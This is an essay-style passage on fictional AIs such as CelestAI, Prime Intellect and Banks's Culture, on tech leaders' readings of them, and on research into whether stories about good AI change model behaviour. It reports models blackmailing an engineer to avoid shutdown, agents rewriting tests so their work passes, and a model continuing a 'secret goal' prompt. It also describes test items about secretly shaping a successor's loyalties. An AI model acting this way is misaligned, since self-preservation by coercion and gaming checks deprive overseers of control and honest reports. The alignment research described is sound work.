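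Hanna could have added a rule against harming intelligent aliens, but according to TV Tropes, she didn't think of it when she wrote CelestAI's limits. The mistake is understandable for someone making a pony game, but if the aliens count as people, it leads to the deaths of far more people than everything else in the story. She might also have prevented this without anticipating aliens. For example, a limit on how much matter CelestAI could use would have protected species unknown on Earth.

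### Two earlier machines

Roger Williams, a programmer from New Orleans, wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel about a similar machine, in 1994 and published it online in 2002. In the second chapter, a man called Lawrence shows a talking computer to sceptics. It has a camera instead of a face and has learned to look expressive by adjusting the camera's focus and a red light. A later model, Prime Intellect, discovers a quirk of physics in its own processors that lets it rearrange matter at will. Iceman evidently knew the book, because Hanna briefly dreams that CelestAI will do the same, then tells herself not to indulge in magical thinking.

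Prime Intellect obeys the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories. A robot must protect humans from harm, obey their orders unless this conflicts with protecting them, and protect itself unless this conflicts with either duty. Prime Intellect takes the laws literally, so it makes everybody immortal and gives them whatever they ask for. TV Tropes' *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* notes that one woman, Caroline, was dying of cancer when this happened and isn't grateful. According to Goodreads' *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, she "finds no meaning in this life of purposeless ease" and turns to violent exhibitionism.

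Prime Intellect overlooks the value of having something at stake. Because it puts preventing harm before obeying orders, no request for a life with real danger can outweigh even the smallest risk of death. Late in the novel, Caroline has to find a way off a ship. She plans to build some kind of craft by hand and carry the pieces through the ship, and expects the work to take years. The job is miserable by most standards, but she can't get the result just by asking for it.

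CelestAI would have handled Caroline better. If people value difficulty, it gives them difficulty, so David has to learn magic from the beginning although it could have put the knowledge in his head. It even lets some people die if they ask to and it is convinced that this would satisfy their values. Yudkowsky's complaint about the Culture would still apply, since CelestAI doesn't need David to learn magic in order to help anyone. But a machine that satisfies many different values is much better than one that puts safety above all of them.

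In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), a man called Stephen Grass wakes up in a stone cell. He is younger and has regained a lost fingertip, but his wedding ring is gone. The most beautiful woman he has ever seen is with him, and she was born five minutes ago. A withered figure appears and explains that it is an AI whose maker wanted people to be happy. It has concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible, so it has sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and has created ideal partners for both.

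The maker wasn't careless, and gave the AI 107 precautions. One was that it must never want to tamper with people's minds. This was sensible, but it is also why Stephen has lost his wife. The AI couldn't adjust a husband and wife to suit each other perfectly, so it gave each of them a new partner. CelestAI, under a looser rule, would have offered to adjust them.

Stephen protests that he doesn't want any of this. The AI replies that it understands him completely and can predict every argument he will make, but that his objection isn't on its list. The AI misses two things he values: his loyalty to a particular woman and his right to decide about his own life. It expects him to be happier within about a week, and it may well be right. But a man who has promised to love his wife doesn't want to become someone who has forgotten her, even if he would be happier.

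One of the precautions does work. The AI must die if 90% of humanity asks it to, and 89.8% already have. The other 0.2% needed, about 14 million of the roughly 6.8 billion people alive in 2009, ask before the conversation ends. But the AI has finished its work by then, and its changes stay in place. If the maker had required a vote before any large change, the same 90% could have kept their homes and families.

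### Readers who would say yes

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought Stephen's new life sounded rather good. One pointed out that the men would have a noble quest, since they would have to rebuild technology to reach the women again. Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it, and whether as many women would defend a version told from the wife's side. Another reader complained that women appear in the story only as romantic partners, with no mention of female colleagues or friends Stephen might miss.

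CelestAI has many more defenders. *my favorite depiction of utopia*, a later LessWrong post, lists both stories alongside the Culture as utopian "or utopia-adjacent" worlds. According to the Eldraeverse commentary, the humans in Iceman's story were absurdly lucky compared with everybody else who experiments with godlike machines. They survive as recognisable versions of themselves and get much of what they want. A LessWrong user wrote that CelestAI would be a relatively good outcome, and one they could live with, because the most likely outcome might be worse.

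That last argument depends on the alternative to CelestAI. CelestAI is better than a plague that makes everyone smile. If Hanna was right that a dangerous AI was coming anyway, she may have made the best choice she had, and TV Tropes finds hints in the story that she thought so. But most readers who would accept the offer seem to be comparing Equestria with their present lives, and CelestAI can control how that comparison turns out. It would be fairer to compare Equestria with the lives they could have had if nobody had built CelestAI, or if Hanna had spent another year on the definitions.

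Iceman has made a similar argument about real machines. In a LessWrong exchange listed in *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, someone doubted that AI romantic partners are good for their users. Iceman asked, "Compared to what alternative?" and said that many men were already suffering. The other person replied that companies were making money from the symptoms of loneliness when someone should be treating the causes. David could have had the same argument with CelestAI. Butterscotch makes him happier, but the company that gives him Butterscotch has no interest in helping him make friends elsewhere.

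Readers also disagree about whether uploading keeps a person alive. CelestAI destroys the brain it copies. David survives in a pleasant new home if a pony with all his memories is still David, but if the pony is only someone very like him, he has agreed to die. CelestAI doesn't have to settle this question before uploading him, because it only needs his consent.

### Iceman's second thoughts

Iceman has since come to doubt the theory of AI behind the story. In comments on LessWrong, Iceman says Yudkowsky's institute expected researchers to build AI around an explicit goal, and this AI to improve itself very suddenly. The systems that succeeded came from deep learning instead. Engineers adjust billions of numbers, a little at a time, until a model predicts text well, and nobody writes down a goal such as "satisfy values". Iceman saw no sign that such systems were about to suddenly improve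 themselves, or that this kind of training would produce one that behaved well until it was strong enough to turn on people.

*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* adds a reason to expect better. It argues that a language model's values should be predictable from the text it learned from, and much less relentless than a maximiser's. Human writing is full of examples of what consent means, including many where someone got it unfairly. A model that learned from them would be unlikely to treat a drunk man's yes as valid consent.

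CelestAI understands human morality well enough to discuss it but has no reason to act on it. LessWrong readers had argued about this possibility years earlier, in the comments on the story of Stephen Grass. One thought that a machine able to interpret a request would also grasp its obvious meaning. Another replied that a machine can understand what people mean and still care only about what they literally asked for. Language models now usually grasp what people mean, which largely settles the question of understanding, but it is less clear how reliably training makes them care about it.

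Iceman also thought people who warn about AI should meet the standard of computer security researchers, who expect anyone reporting a weakness to demonstrate an attack that uses it. Others objected that a missing demonstration doesn't prove a system safe. One mentioned that cryptographers were already holding a conference on the threat from quantum computers in 2006, when such machines had only factored the number 15. But the cryptographers had a proof that a larger machine would break their codes, and nobody has a similar proof about CelestAI.

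The best reply came from a reader who argued that AI won't improve itself suddenly, if it ever does, until it can develop its own software without close help from a skilled programmer. AI couldn't yet do that, so the lack of a sudden leap was no evidence against one. Iceman's observation that nothing dramatic had happened was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, though people still directed much of the work, so the next few years will be a much better test.

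Training has changed as well. In 2025 and 2026, companies relied heavily on reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents that carry out long tasks. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. This brings back something like Hanna's problem, because someone has to define the score, and a model can find unintended ways to earn it. Some agents have done so, for example by changing the test that a program was supposed to pass instead of fixing the program.

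Such cheating supports the story's point about exact definitions, but it isn't strong evidence that the agents have a single goal like CelestAI's. They also do a lot of work without cheating, and the same model may cheat on one task and give up on the next. An optimiser with a fixed goal would cheat whenever that helped it reach the goal. Training can give a model habits that earned high scores without making a high score its goal, much as a child may keep saying "please" after the rewards have stopped. On present evidence, these models are probably not much like CelestAI, though longer and harder training could make them more like it.

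The problem with consent doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose a company trains a sales agent and scores each conversation 1 if the customer says yes and 0 if not. A clear explanation persuades 10% of customers, and flattering the lonely ones raises this to 15%. Training will favour flattery even if the model has no plans and no understanding that it is exploiting anyone. The company could instead wait a year and score a conversation 1 only if the customer is still glad they agreed. That would work quite well as long as the agent didn't keep the customer company during that year, since more flattery could keep them glad.

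## What technologists and their critics take from the Culture

Elon Musk of SpaceX has named boats after Banks's starships. Amazon, which Jeff Bezos founded, has twice tried to film the novels. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook chose one for a book club. Two leading figures in AI, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, have used the Culture to describe the future they hope for. Critics accuse some of these men of misunderstanding Banks, who was a socialist, or of using his work to excuse the harm their companies do.

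Readers can enjoy the Culture novels and their spaceship names without wanting to live in that world or treating the books as a guide to the future. But Musk and Amodei have drawn conclusions from the books, so their reasoning needs closer attention than their taste.

### Ship names, a book club and a television series

SpaceX lands its rockets on uncrewed barges at sea. Musk named two of them *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, after ships in *The Player of Games*. He also originally called the brain implant from his company Neuralink a "neural lace", after a telepathic device in the novels, according to Constance Grady's Vox article *The tech billionaires are missing the point of their favorite sci-fi series* (2025).

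In June 2018 Musk described himself on Twitter as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". "Anarchist" is an odd word for an employer who, as Grady notes, was facing criticism for union busting that year. Carroll, in *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*, repeats a Guardian writer's question about whether Musk had read any of the books. He probably had, because in December 2019 he advised people to read *The Player of Games* and *Surface Detail* before *Excession*.

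Zuckerberg picked *The Player of Games* in 2015 for A Year of Books, his public reading list. Bezos told the news site GeekWire in 2018 that the Culture series was one of his absolute favourites and had "a utopian element to it that I find very attractive". Amazon acquired the rights that year and planned a miniseries of *Consider Phlebas*. A critic quoted on the blog Velcro City called this the ultimate example of capitalism absorbing revolutionary ideas. Amazon dropped the miniseries in August 2020 and tried again in February 2025, but had released nothing by the time Grady's article appeared that May.

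Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects his remarks about Banks. He has called the series "brilliant" and "formative", and "the best picture of a post-AGI future". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at every kind of intellectual work. In a 2020 podcast, he described the Culture as a picture of the universe once humanity has created AI and lives alongside it.

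In the novels, though, species other than ours founded the Culture, thousands of years before one of its ships reached Earth. Its citizens already have the redesigned genes that Banks thought we would need before we could live as they do. Hassabis can still borrow the picture, but it shows how people much milder than us might live with AI.

### Musk on the end of money

At an investment forum in Washington on 19 November 2025, Musk predicted that AI and robots would make work optional. Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* reports that he compared such work to growing vegetables, which some people do for pleasure although they could buy them in a shop. According to Fortune (2025), he then said of the Culture series, "In those books, money doesn't exist," and guessed that money would eventually stop mattering in reality too. Borbon's *Elon Musk predicts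 work will be ‘optional,’ money ‘irrelevant’ due to AI* adds that Musk pointed to the series for an idea of what a "probable positive AI future is like".

On a podcast that Fortune covered in December, Musk argued that people won't need money once machines can satisfy all human needs, because money is "a database for labor allocation".

This is only half right. Wages steer people towards the jobs that others want done, and that function would disappear if robots did all the work. But money also rations goods, which is why Banks compared a cheque book to a ration book. At the forum, Musk himself said that power, electricity and mass would still limit what people could have. If one person wants electricity for a palace and another wants the same electricity for a telescope, somebody has to choose between them.

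In the Culture, citizens can vote on such questions, and nobody owns the factories. On Earth, the owners of the robots and power stations would decide, unless governments or voters changed who owned them. Generous owners might create something like Banks's economy, but selfish ones could leave people with neither wages nor goods. Musk mentions only one of the changes Banks made when he abolished money and private property, though his argument depends on both.

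### Amodei on why the Culture wins

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discusses *The Player of Games* at the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay about the good AI could do. In the novel, Gurgeh, a game player from the Culture, beats the emperor of Azad at the game that decides who rules. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are a "winning strategy", even in a contest designed by a ruthless society.

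Amodei explains why in a passage that Lockwood reproduces in notes on the essay. He argues that the Culture's values are the sum of "a million small decisions" that tend to bring everyone onto the same side. Intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy build on each other over time, which destructive impulses often don't. In the essay's closing lines, which daHIFI (2024) posted to the forum MetaFilter in *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right*, he writes that these intuitions eventually lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values. He thinks humanity was already heading there, "at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could get us there sooner.

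The novel can't be evidence for this, because Banks decided who would win. It isn't a very good illustration either, because the more cooperative society won with the help of blackmail and the threat of force.

The argument about small decisions can stand without the novel, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple way to test it. Suppose two countries each score 3 points in a round when both cooperate, and 1 when both betray. If only one betrays, it scores 5 and the other scores nothing. Suppose also that each country cooperates until the other betrays it, and never cooperates again after that. Let w be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Then a country can expect these totals:

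from always cooperating: 3 ÷ (1 − w)

from always betraying: 5 + w ÷ (1 − w)

| Chance of another round | Total from cooperating | Total from betraying |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 14 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 20% | 3.75 | 5.25 |

Cooperation works better than betrayal whenever the chance of meeting again is above 50%. This supports Amodei's view in the case of neighbours, trading partners and most countries, who expect to deal with each other for a long time. But very powerful AI, which Amodei hopes will hurry us towards cooperation, could let one side win so completely that the other never gets another turn. That would lower the chance of meeting again and make betrayal more attractive.

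Earlier in the essay, Amodei recommends an "entente strategy" rather than leaving the outcome to kindness. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of computer chips, keep chips from its adversaries and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". It would then share the benefits of AI with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. This may be wise, but the coalition wouldn't need such a large advantage if decent values reliably won by themselves.

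Heath's comparison of the Culture to a chain letter suggests a less comforting explanation, that the Culture spreads simply because people find it attractive. If so, its success doesn't show that its values are good. Amodei's argument depends on the winning values being good ones, and history only partly supports that. Slavery lasted for thousands of years before most countries abolished it, so a historian writing in 1700 might have called it a winning strategy.

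Amodei also rejects much of what Banks offers. He is sceptical that an AI could plan an economy, and he doesn't think governments should hand their economic policy to one even if it could. His unwillingness to give an AI that authority makes it hard to accept the charge in *Machina Deus*, a Continuations blog post, that his essay hides "a deep longing for a submission to gods".

A better objection came from a MetaFilter reader, who thought Amodei had imagined advanced AI and "fully automated luxury space communism" together without explaining who would pay for all the medical research or why. A company might earn more from addictive chatbots. Amodei accepts that the present economic system will eventually stop making sense, but leaves its replacement to a "broader societal conversation".

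### A socialist author with very rich readers

Grady finds Banks "an odd choice for a bunch of tech billionaires", since he was a socialist who openly hated the super-rich. She contrasts their love of the books with their support for Donald Trump. Blood Knife, an online magazine, goes further and argues that a society like the Culture would seek out people like Musk and Bezos and take away their power. Such a society would probably do so gently, as the Culture does with its own megalomaniacs.

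The science fiction writer Charles Stross argues more broadly, in *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction…* (Scientific American, 2023), that the men in charge of technology have mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. He repeats a popular joke about a company that proudly builds the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Stross says that science fiction writers are entertainers trying to earn a living, and that "any foresight is strictly coincidental".

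This is good advice about treating novels as forecasts, but the joke doesn't suit the Culture, which Stross himself calls a "galactic socialist utopia". Walter (2026), in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, says that the Culture really is the automated utopia Musk claims to be building, but that Musk's class prevents him from seeing what else it is. On this view, Musk has left out something Banks wanted rather than copied something he feared.

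Plenty of people who aren't rich have overlooked the part about property, including the critics who called the Culture a libertarian ideal, so class might explain why a very rich man would overlook it, but not why everyone else did.

The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, takes Musk's side in *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here*. It doesn't dispute that Banks said he "pretty much" despised American libertarianism, but it argues that capitalism is the way to reach a society like the Culture. It says Marx expected true communism to arrive only after capitalism had become productive enough to end scarcity. In the Institute's view, entrepreneurs provide that productivity, which makes Musk and Bezos "the very handmaids of that world to come".

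Banks gave this view some support in 1989, when he said that something like the Culture could just about evolve from capitalism. But the Adam Smith Institute leaves out a step Marx expected, in which the workers take over what the capitalists built. That step matters because a country can have enough food for everyone and still have hungry people. The Institute, like Jacobs, doubts that scarcity can end completely.

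Banks and his billionaire readers shared the hope that AIs more decent than we are might help us reach utopia, so readers who take that hope from the novels have understood him. But Banks also said that we would have to let the machines be themselves, and in the Culture they are citizens. If a company owned a conscious AI and rented it out by the hour, the Culture would probably call that slavery.

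### TESCREAL and the excuse of Special Circumstances

Boucher and McAvan, of Deakin University in Australia, agree that the billionaires misread Banks, but they are more interested in how the billionaires benefit from it. They connect the misreading to TESCREAL, a label that computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres set out in a 2024 article. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

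Transhumanists and extropians want to overcome human limits with technology. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself at a runaway pace, and cosmists want people or digital minds to spread across the universe. Rationalism here includes the movement around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the far future.

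Boucher and McAvan think the combination of effective altruism and longtermism is the most dangerous part, and offer a calculation to show why. They take from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the idea that the future could contain 10^58 digital lives. About 10^10 people will be alive in the middle of this century, so their share of the total is

10^10 ÷ 10^58 = 10^−48

The two scholars conclude that people alive today count for almost nothing in this way of thinking, and call its implications genocidal.

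A tiny share doesn't make anyone disposable, since each person could be one of 10^58 and still count as much as any other. The danger comes when someone starts to trade lives. Suppose a plan would cost 10^10 lives now but raise the chance of getting those 10^58 future lives by p. A simple count of expected lives favours the plan if

p × 10^58 > 10^10, or p > 10^−48

Nobody can estimate such a small probability, so anyone who trusted this sum could use it to justify practically anything.

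But if reckless development might prevent all those future lives, the same sum would justify delaying AI for a century to make it very slightly safer, so it isn't a reason to build AI quickly. Someone who truly wanted as many happy minds as possible should also find the Culture of Banks's novels appalling. Its thirty trillion citizens (3 × 10^13) are almost nothing beside 10^58. The Culture leaves planets alone and doesn't fill its computers with digital people, and its citizens think it good manners to die at about 400.

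The argument about Special Circumstances is stronger and doesn't depend on these numbers. Boucher and McAvan point out that AI developers expect abundance to follow a painful period in which AI takes over much of people's work. The Culture gives developers an attractive picture of that abundance. They can also use Special Circumstances to excuse the painful period, because its agents lie, blackmail and kill so that others can live in peace.

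Boucher and McAvan compare the conduct of Banks's secret service to the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt's "state of exception", in which a ruler suspends the normal rules to deal with a crisis. They think Banks treats the service ironically. A reader who misses the irony may decide that manipulating people is fine if the goal is good enough.

This describes well how an admirer could misuse the novels, but it is less clear that any of these admirers has. None of the remarks by technology leaders that Boucher and McAvan quote mentions Special Circumstances, secrecy or necessary harm. People, including Soviet planners, also excused present suffering with promises of future plenty long before Banks wrote the novels.

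Amodei would have been a better example. Besides military superiority for democracies, he imagines an AI in everyone's pocket that would help dissidents organise and that dictators couldn't block. This resembles Contact's work. But Amodei published his plan under his own name and invited people to disagree with it, whereas the Culture's agents never told Gurgeh what they had done to him.

Boucher and McAvan sometimes draw large conclusions from little evidence. The family office that manages Musk's private affairs is called Excession. From this they infer that he sees himself as a superior intellect beyond ordinary morality, like the mysterious object in Banks's novel of that name, manipulating both AI systems and the president, though he may simply like the book. They also list Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among those who have declared a preference for Banks, but their evidence is only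 that commentators often compare his plans to the Culture.

The paper is about careless reading, but it also makes mistakes about the books. It describes Musk's barges as rockets and wrongly traces the barges' names to *Excession*. It also describes a Grand Marshal killing the emperor of Azad, who in fact died when his own shot bounced back at him.

Boucher and McAvan do not claim that fiction determines what the billionaires do. They call Banks's novels "ideological readymades", stories already available when someone needs to justify a plan. By the end they blame Banks too, because he imagined machine minds as equal or superior to humans. That describes the novels fairly, but it means that the billionaires' faith in superintelligent machines comes from reading Banks correctly, and that their mistake is about politics.

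### Rationalists who dislike the Culture

Rationalists have written some of the best-known criticism of the Culture, even though the TESCREAL label suggests a movement with a common destination and the Culture looks like a natural candidate. Yudkowsky complained in *Amputation of Destiny* that the Minds leave humans nothing important to do, Max Harms considers the Culture far from perfect, and boristhebrave reads it as a dystopia.

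Readers of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter also disagree about the Culture. One, who values freedom mainly for its results, was surprised to see people treat it "as so overwhelmingly a bad outcome". Another likes the novels but shares boristhebrave's objection that the humans in them are pets.

Boucher and McAvan acknowledge such disagreements. They name Yudkowsky as a leading opponent of the runaway AI that singularitarians look forward to. They also note that Peter Thiel, an investor they count among the technology elite, prefers Tolkien, Asimov, Heinlein and Neal Stephenson. They could reply that these people all expect superintelligence to shape the future, even if they want different futures. Many of them do expect this, but that doesn't mean they share a picture of a good future.

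### How to tell influence from decoration

The Culture is "by far the most common answer" when people describe a good future with AI, according to Educating Silicon's *My AI reading list* (2025). The claim is plausible, but the blog gives no count. Even a careful count wouldn't show that Banks had changed anyone's mind, because people may decide what they want first and then mention the best-known story that resembles it. They have few such stories to choose from, and boristhebrave wrote the essay on the Culture as a dystopia after hearing people ask for more fiction about good superintelligence.

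For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They found that literature played a part in six areas: what researchers study, why they chose the career, how they form a community, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics and how they imagine the social effects of their research.

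A major British AI research centre has named one communal space after Banks and another after Asimov, and one researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Interviewees also mentioned the Culture novels as models of futures their research might lead to. Other books had more definite effects. One researcher said that Asimov's robot stories were a key reason for wanting to work on robots. Another said that William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made his team think about a cooler interface, though it didn't give them their research ideas.

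This pilot study relied on people's memories of what had influenced them. Most people find it hard to say why they chose a career, and someone who loves a book may overstate its influence. The study didn't have anyone read a novel and then answer questions about AI, so it can't show how much any novel changes a reader's opinions.

To test whether reading about the Culture makes people more willing to let a machine make important decisions, researchers could randomly assign them to read a Culture story, a darker story about AI or something unrelated, and then ask them. Suppose half of ordinary readers would say yes after the unrelated story and 55% after the Culture story. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the experiment would need about 1,560 people in each group. It would still reveal little about how Banks influenced an executive who read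 him at 16 and has been thinking about AI ever since.

Evidence that fiction influenced an individual has to come from what that person did. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, warns that claims of direct influence are very rare and often apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, as people like to say. A better example is the space elevator in one of Clarke's novels, which inspired Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, to spend six months with other scientists trying to design a real one. They failed.

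Nothing these five men have publicly done with the Culture is as clear as that. SpaceX would have needed barges even if Musk hadn't named them after Culture ships. Neuralink is a closer match, because it is trying to build something that resembles Banks's neural lace. But scientists were putting electrodes into human brains before Neuralink existed, so it would help to know whether any feature of its implant came from the books. Hassabis does claim to have been influenced when he uses the word "formative", but to make that influence clear he would have to name a decision he might otherwise have made differently.

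Counting mentions of Banks can also understate his influence. In a July 2026 post, quoted in Reece (2026), Hassabis wrote about the questions that would remain after people had solved AI's technical problems. He asked what economic models would help everyone thrive in a "post-scarcity world", and what meaning and purpose would be. These are central subjects of the Culture novels, but the passage doesn't mention the books. Banks may have influenced Hassabis so thoroughly that he no longer needs to cite him, or the same questions may occur to anyone who expects machines to do all the work.

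Amodei seems to choose his fiction to suit his argument. His hopeful 2024 essay used the Culture. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a more worried essay from January 2026, opens with a scene from the film *Contact* (unrelated to Banks's organisation of that name). An astronomer who may meet aliens is asked what single question she would put to them. She would ask how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves, a part of the Culture's own history that Banks left out of his books.

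## Whether stories about good AI change how AI models behave

Amodei's January 2026 essay also raises the possibility that science fiction affects how AI models behave. Language models learn from text that includes many stories about AIs rebelling against humanity. In a passage quoted in a critical LessWrong essay, *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, Amodei worries that such stories could lead a model to rebel too. If Amodei is right, stories about kind AIs might help make models kinder.

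### How a model could learn its part from fiction

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how this could happen. Developers first train a model to predict how text continues. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To write a plausible next line, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. After training on enough text, it can portray all sorts of characters, including fictional AIs.

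Developers then train the model on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, and reinforce the replies they like. Marks and colleagues argue that this mostly refines a character the model could already portray. Because the model has learned that the Assistant is an AI, it may make the Assistant act the way AIs usually do in stories when a situation arises that this later training didn't cover.

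The most striking example concerns Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model. When someone wrote the start of its private reasoning, a line about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Claude's later training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the model almost certainly got the idea from the text it was first trained on. But the opening line strongly suggested a villainous character, so the example doesn't show that Claude would behave like one in ordinary use.

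Anthropic wants developers to add more positive "AI role models" to training data, because the familiar ones include HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes a similar hope, and notes that the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, has sponsored projects that bring fiction writers and technologists together. The Culture's Minds are obvious candidates, since they are among the best-known friendly superintelligences in fiction. The people who told boristhebrave that we need more utopias like the Culture may have had human readers in mind, but a second reason to write them is that they could influence AI models trained on them.

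### Four models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

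The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' instructions or secretly make the new model loyal to its own values. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not in the other 1,503, which came from a textbook on AI safety.

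| What the model read | Bad choices, situations in the extra documents | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good AI had by far the largest effect, and the textbook questions show that the model hadn't simply memorised the answers. Removing text about AI also helped, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed research and news as well as fiction, so fiction may not be the cause.

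Much of the benefit remained after all four models went through the same instruction and safety training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about good AI made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The benefit came with a drop of two to four percentage points in average scores on tests of general ability.

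Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI also ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already been trained on many examples of it. If so, developers might do better to keep stories about bad AI and add ones about good AI. But the researchers trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

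### Five thousand novels about helpful machines

The successful documents included passages of science fiction and plot summaries, but also research papers, news articles and lecture transcripts. Nearly all of them went straight to what an AI did and why, so they weren't much like novels. Aaron Silverbook, a writer on LessWrong, had meanwhile tried using whole books.

In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook guessed that training data contained about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaved in 70% of it. A model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars. About 3,000 such books would cost roughly $7,000. They would double the amount of fiction about good AI and raise its share from 30% to 46%.

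People call this sort of project "hyperstition", meaning an idea that helps to make itself true. Scott Alexander once ended a sceptical blog post by saying that if the theory were right, a few thousand books about well-behaved AI would solve alignment. *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) quotes an announcement saying that he thought he was joking, but then gave Silverbook a $5,000 grant to do it.

In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook describes the resulting 5,000 novels, all written by AI. Models are bad at ending a story at the right point, so he gave them old plots to follow. In his version of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has a helpful AI companion that doesn't turn evil later in the story.

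Tice and colleagues added about 880 million tokens of these novels to the later part of a model's training. The novels did much worse than the focused documents, and the researchers call the result negative. They point out that a novel spends most of its words on scenery, plot and other characters. Huck's companion also rarely faces the kind of decision the test covers, and a small model may not learn the connection. The focused documents had an unfair advantage because the researchers wrote them with the test in mind. The novels might have improved the model in ways the test couldn't detect.

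Silverbook's second collection avoided the word "AI" and its bad associations. He generated 40,000 short stories about angelic beings who always help humanity, and gave the beings an invented name, XXF. The plan was to train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings. Tice and colleagues trained a model on nearly 29,000 of them, and it did better than one trained on ordinary text. But they had also removed most text about AI from its training data, which improves scores by itself, so it is unclear how much the stories contributed.

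In *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook calls this result mildly positive but says it made him more pessimistic about fiction. Dense, repetitive statements that the angels are always good, and that the model is one of them, seemed to work better than stories. He suggests trying the AI equivalent of *CocoMelon*, a very simple cartoon for toddlers. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve a model by training it on Banks's novels, because such simple material would leave out his jokes, subplots and moral doubts.

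### Stories in Claude's training

Anthropic has had more success with fiction. In tests it published in 2025, Claude and other companies' models worked as agents in an imaginary company and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason for Claude's behavior. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, which didn't prepare it to act on its own, so it may have treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and done what an AI in such a story would do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

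The researchers had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misconduct in the tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

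Kutasov and colleagues tested the documents with and without about 12,000 stories. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories described an AI having a difficult conversation with a user, including how it handled criticism or set boundaries. They don't know whether this attention to the AI's inner life was necessary or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

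Anthropic's stories may have done better than Silverbook's novels because they were shorter and closer to Claude's situation. But Anthropic also used a more capable model and different tests, so the comparison can't show whether the stories themselves made the difference.

Other methods were more efficient than fiction. In related experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests. Training it on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation reduced this only to 15%, but examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas reduced it to about 1%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that training a model on documents about its intended values changed what it learned from identical training afterwards. Explaining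 the values may be what helps, and either a character's thoughts in a story or a plain essay can do that.

Anthropic has applied these methods to every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5, and it says the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. Its detailed test of that claim used documents about the constitution, so it doesn't show how well the effect of stories alone lasts.

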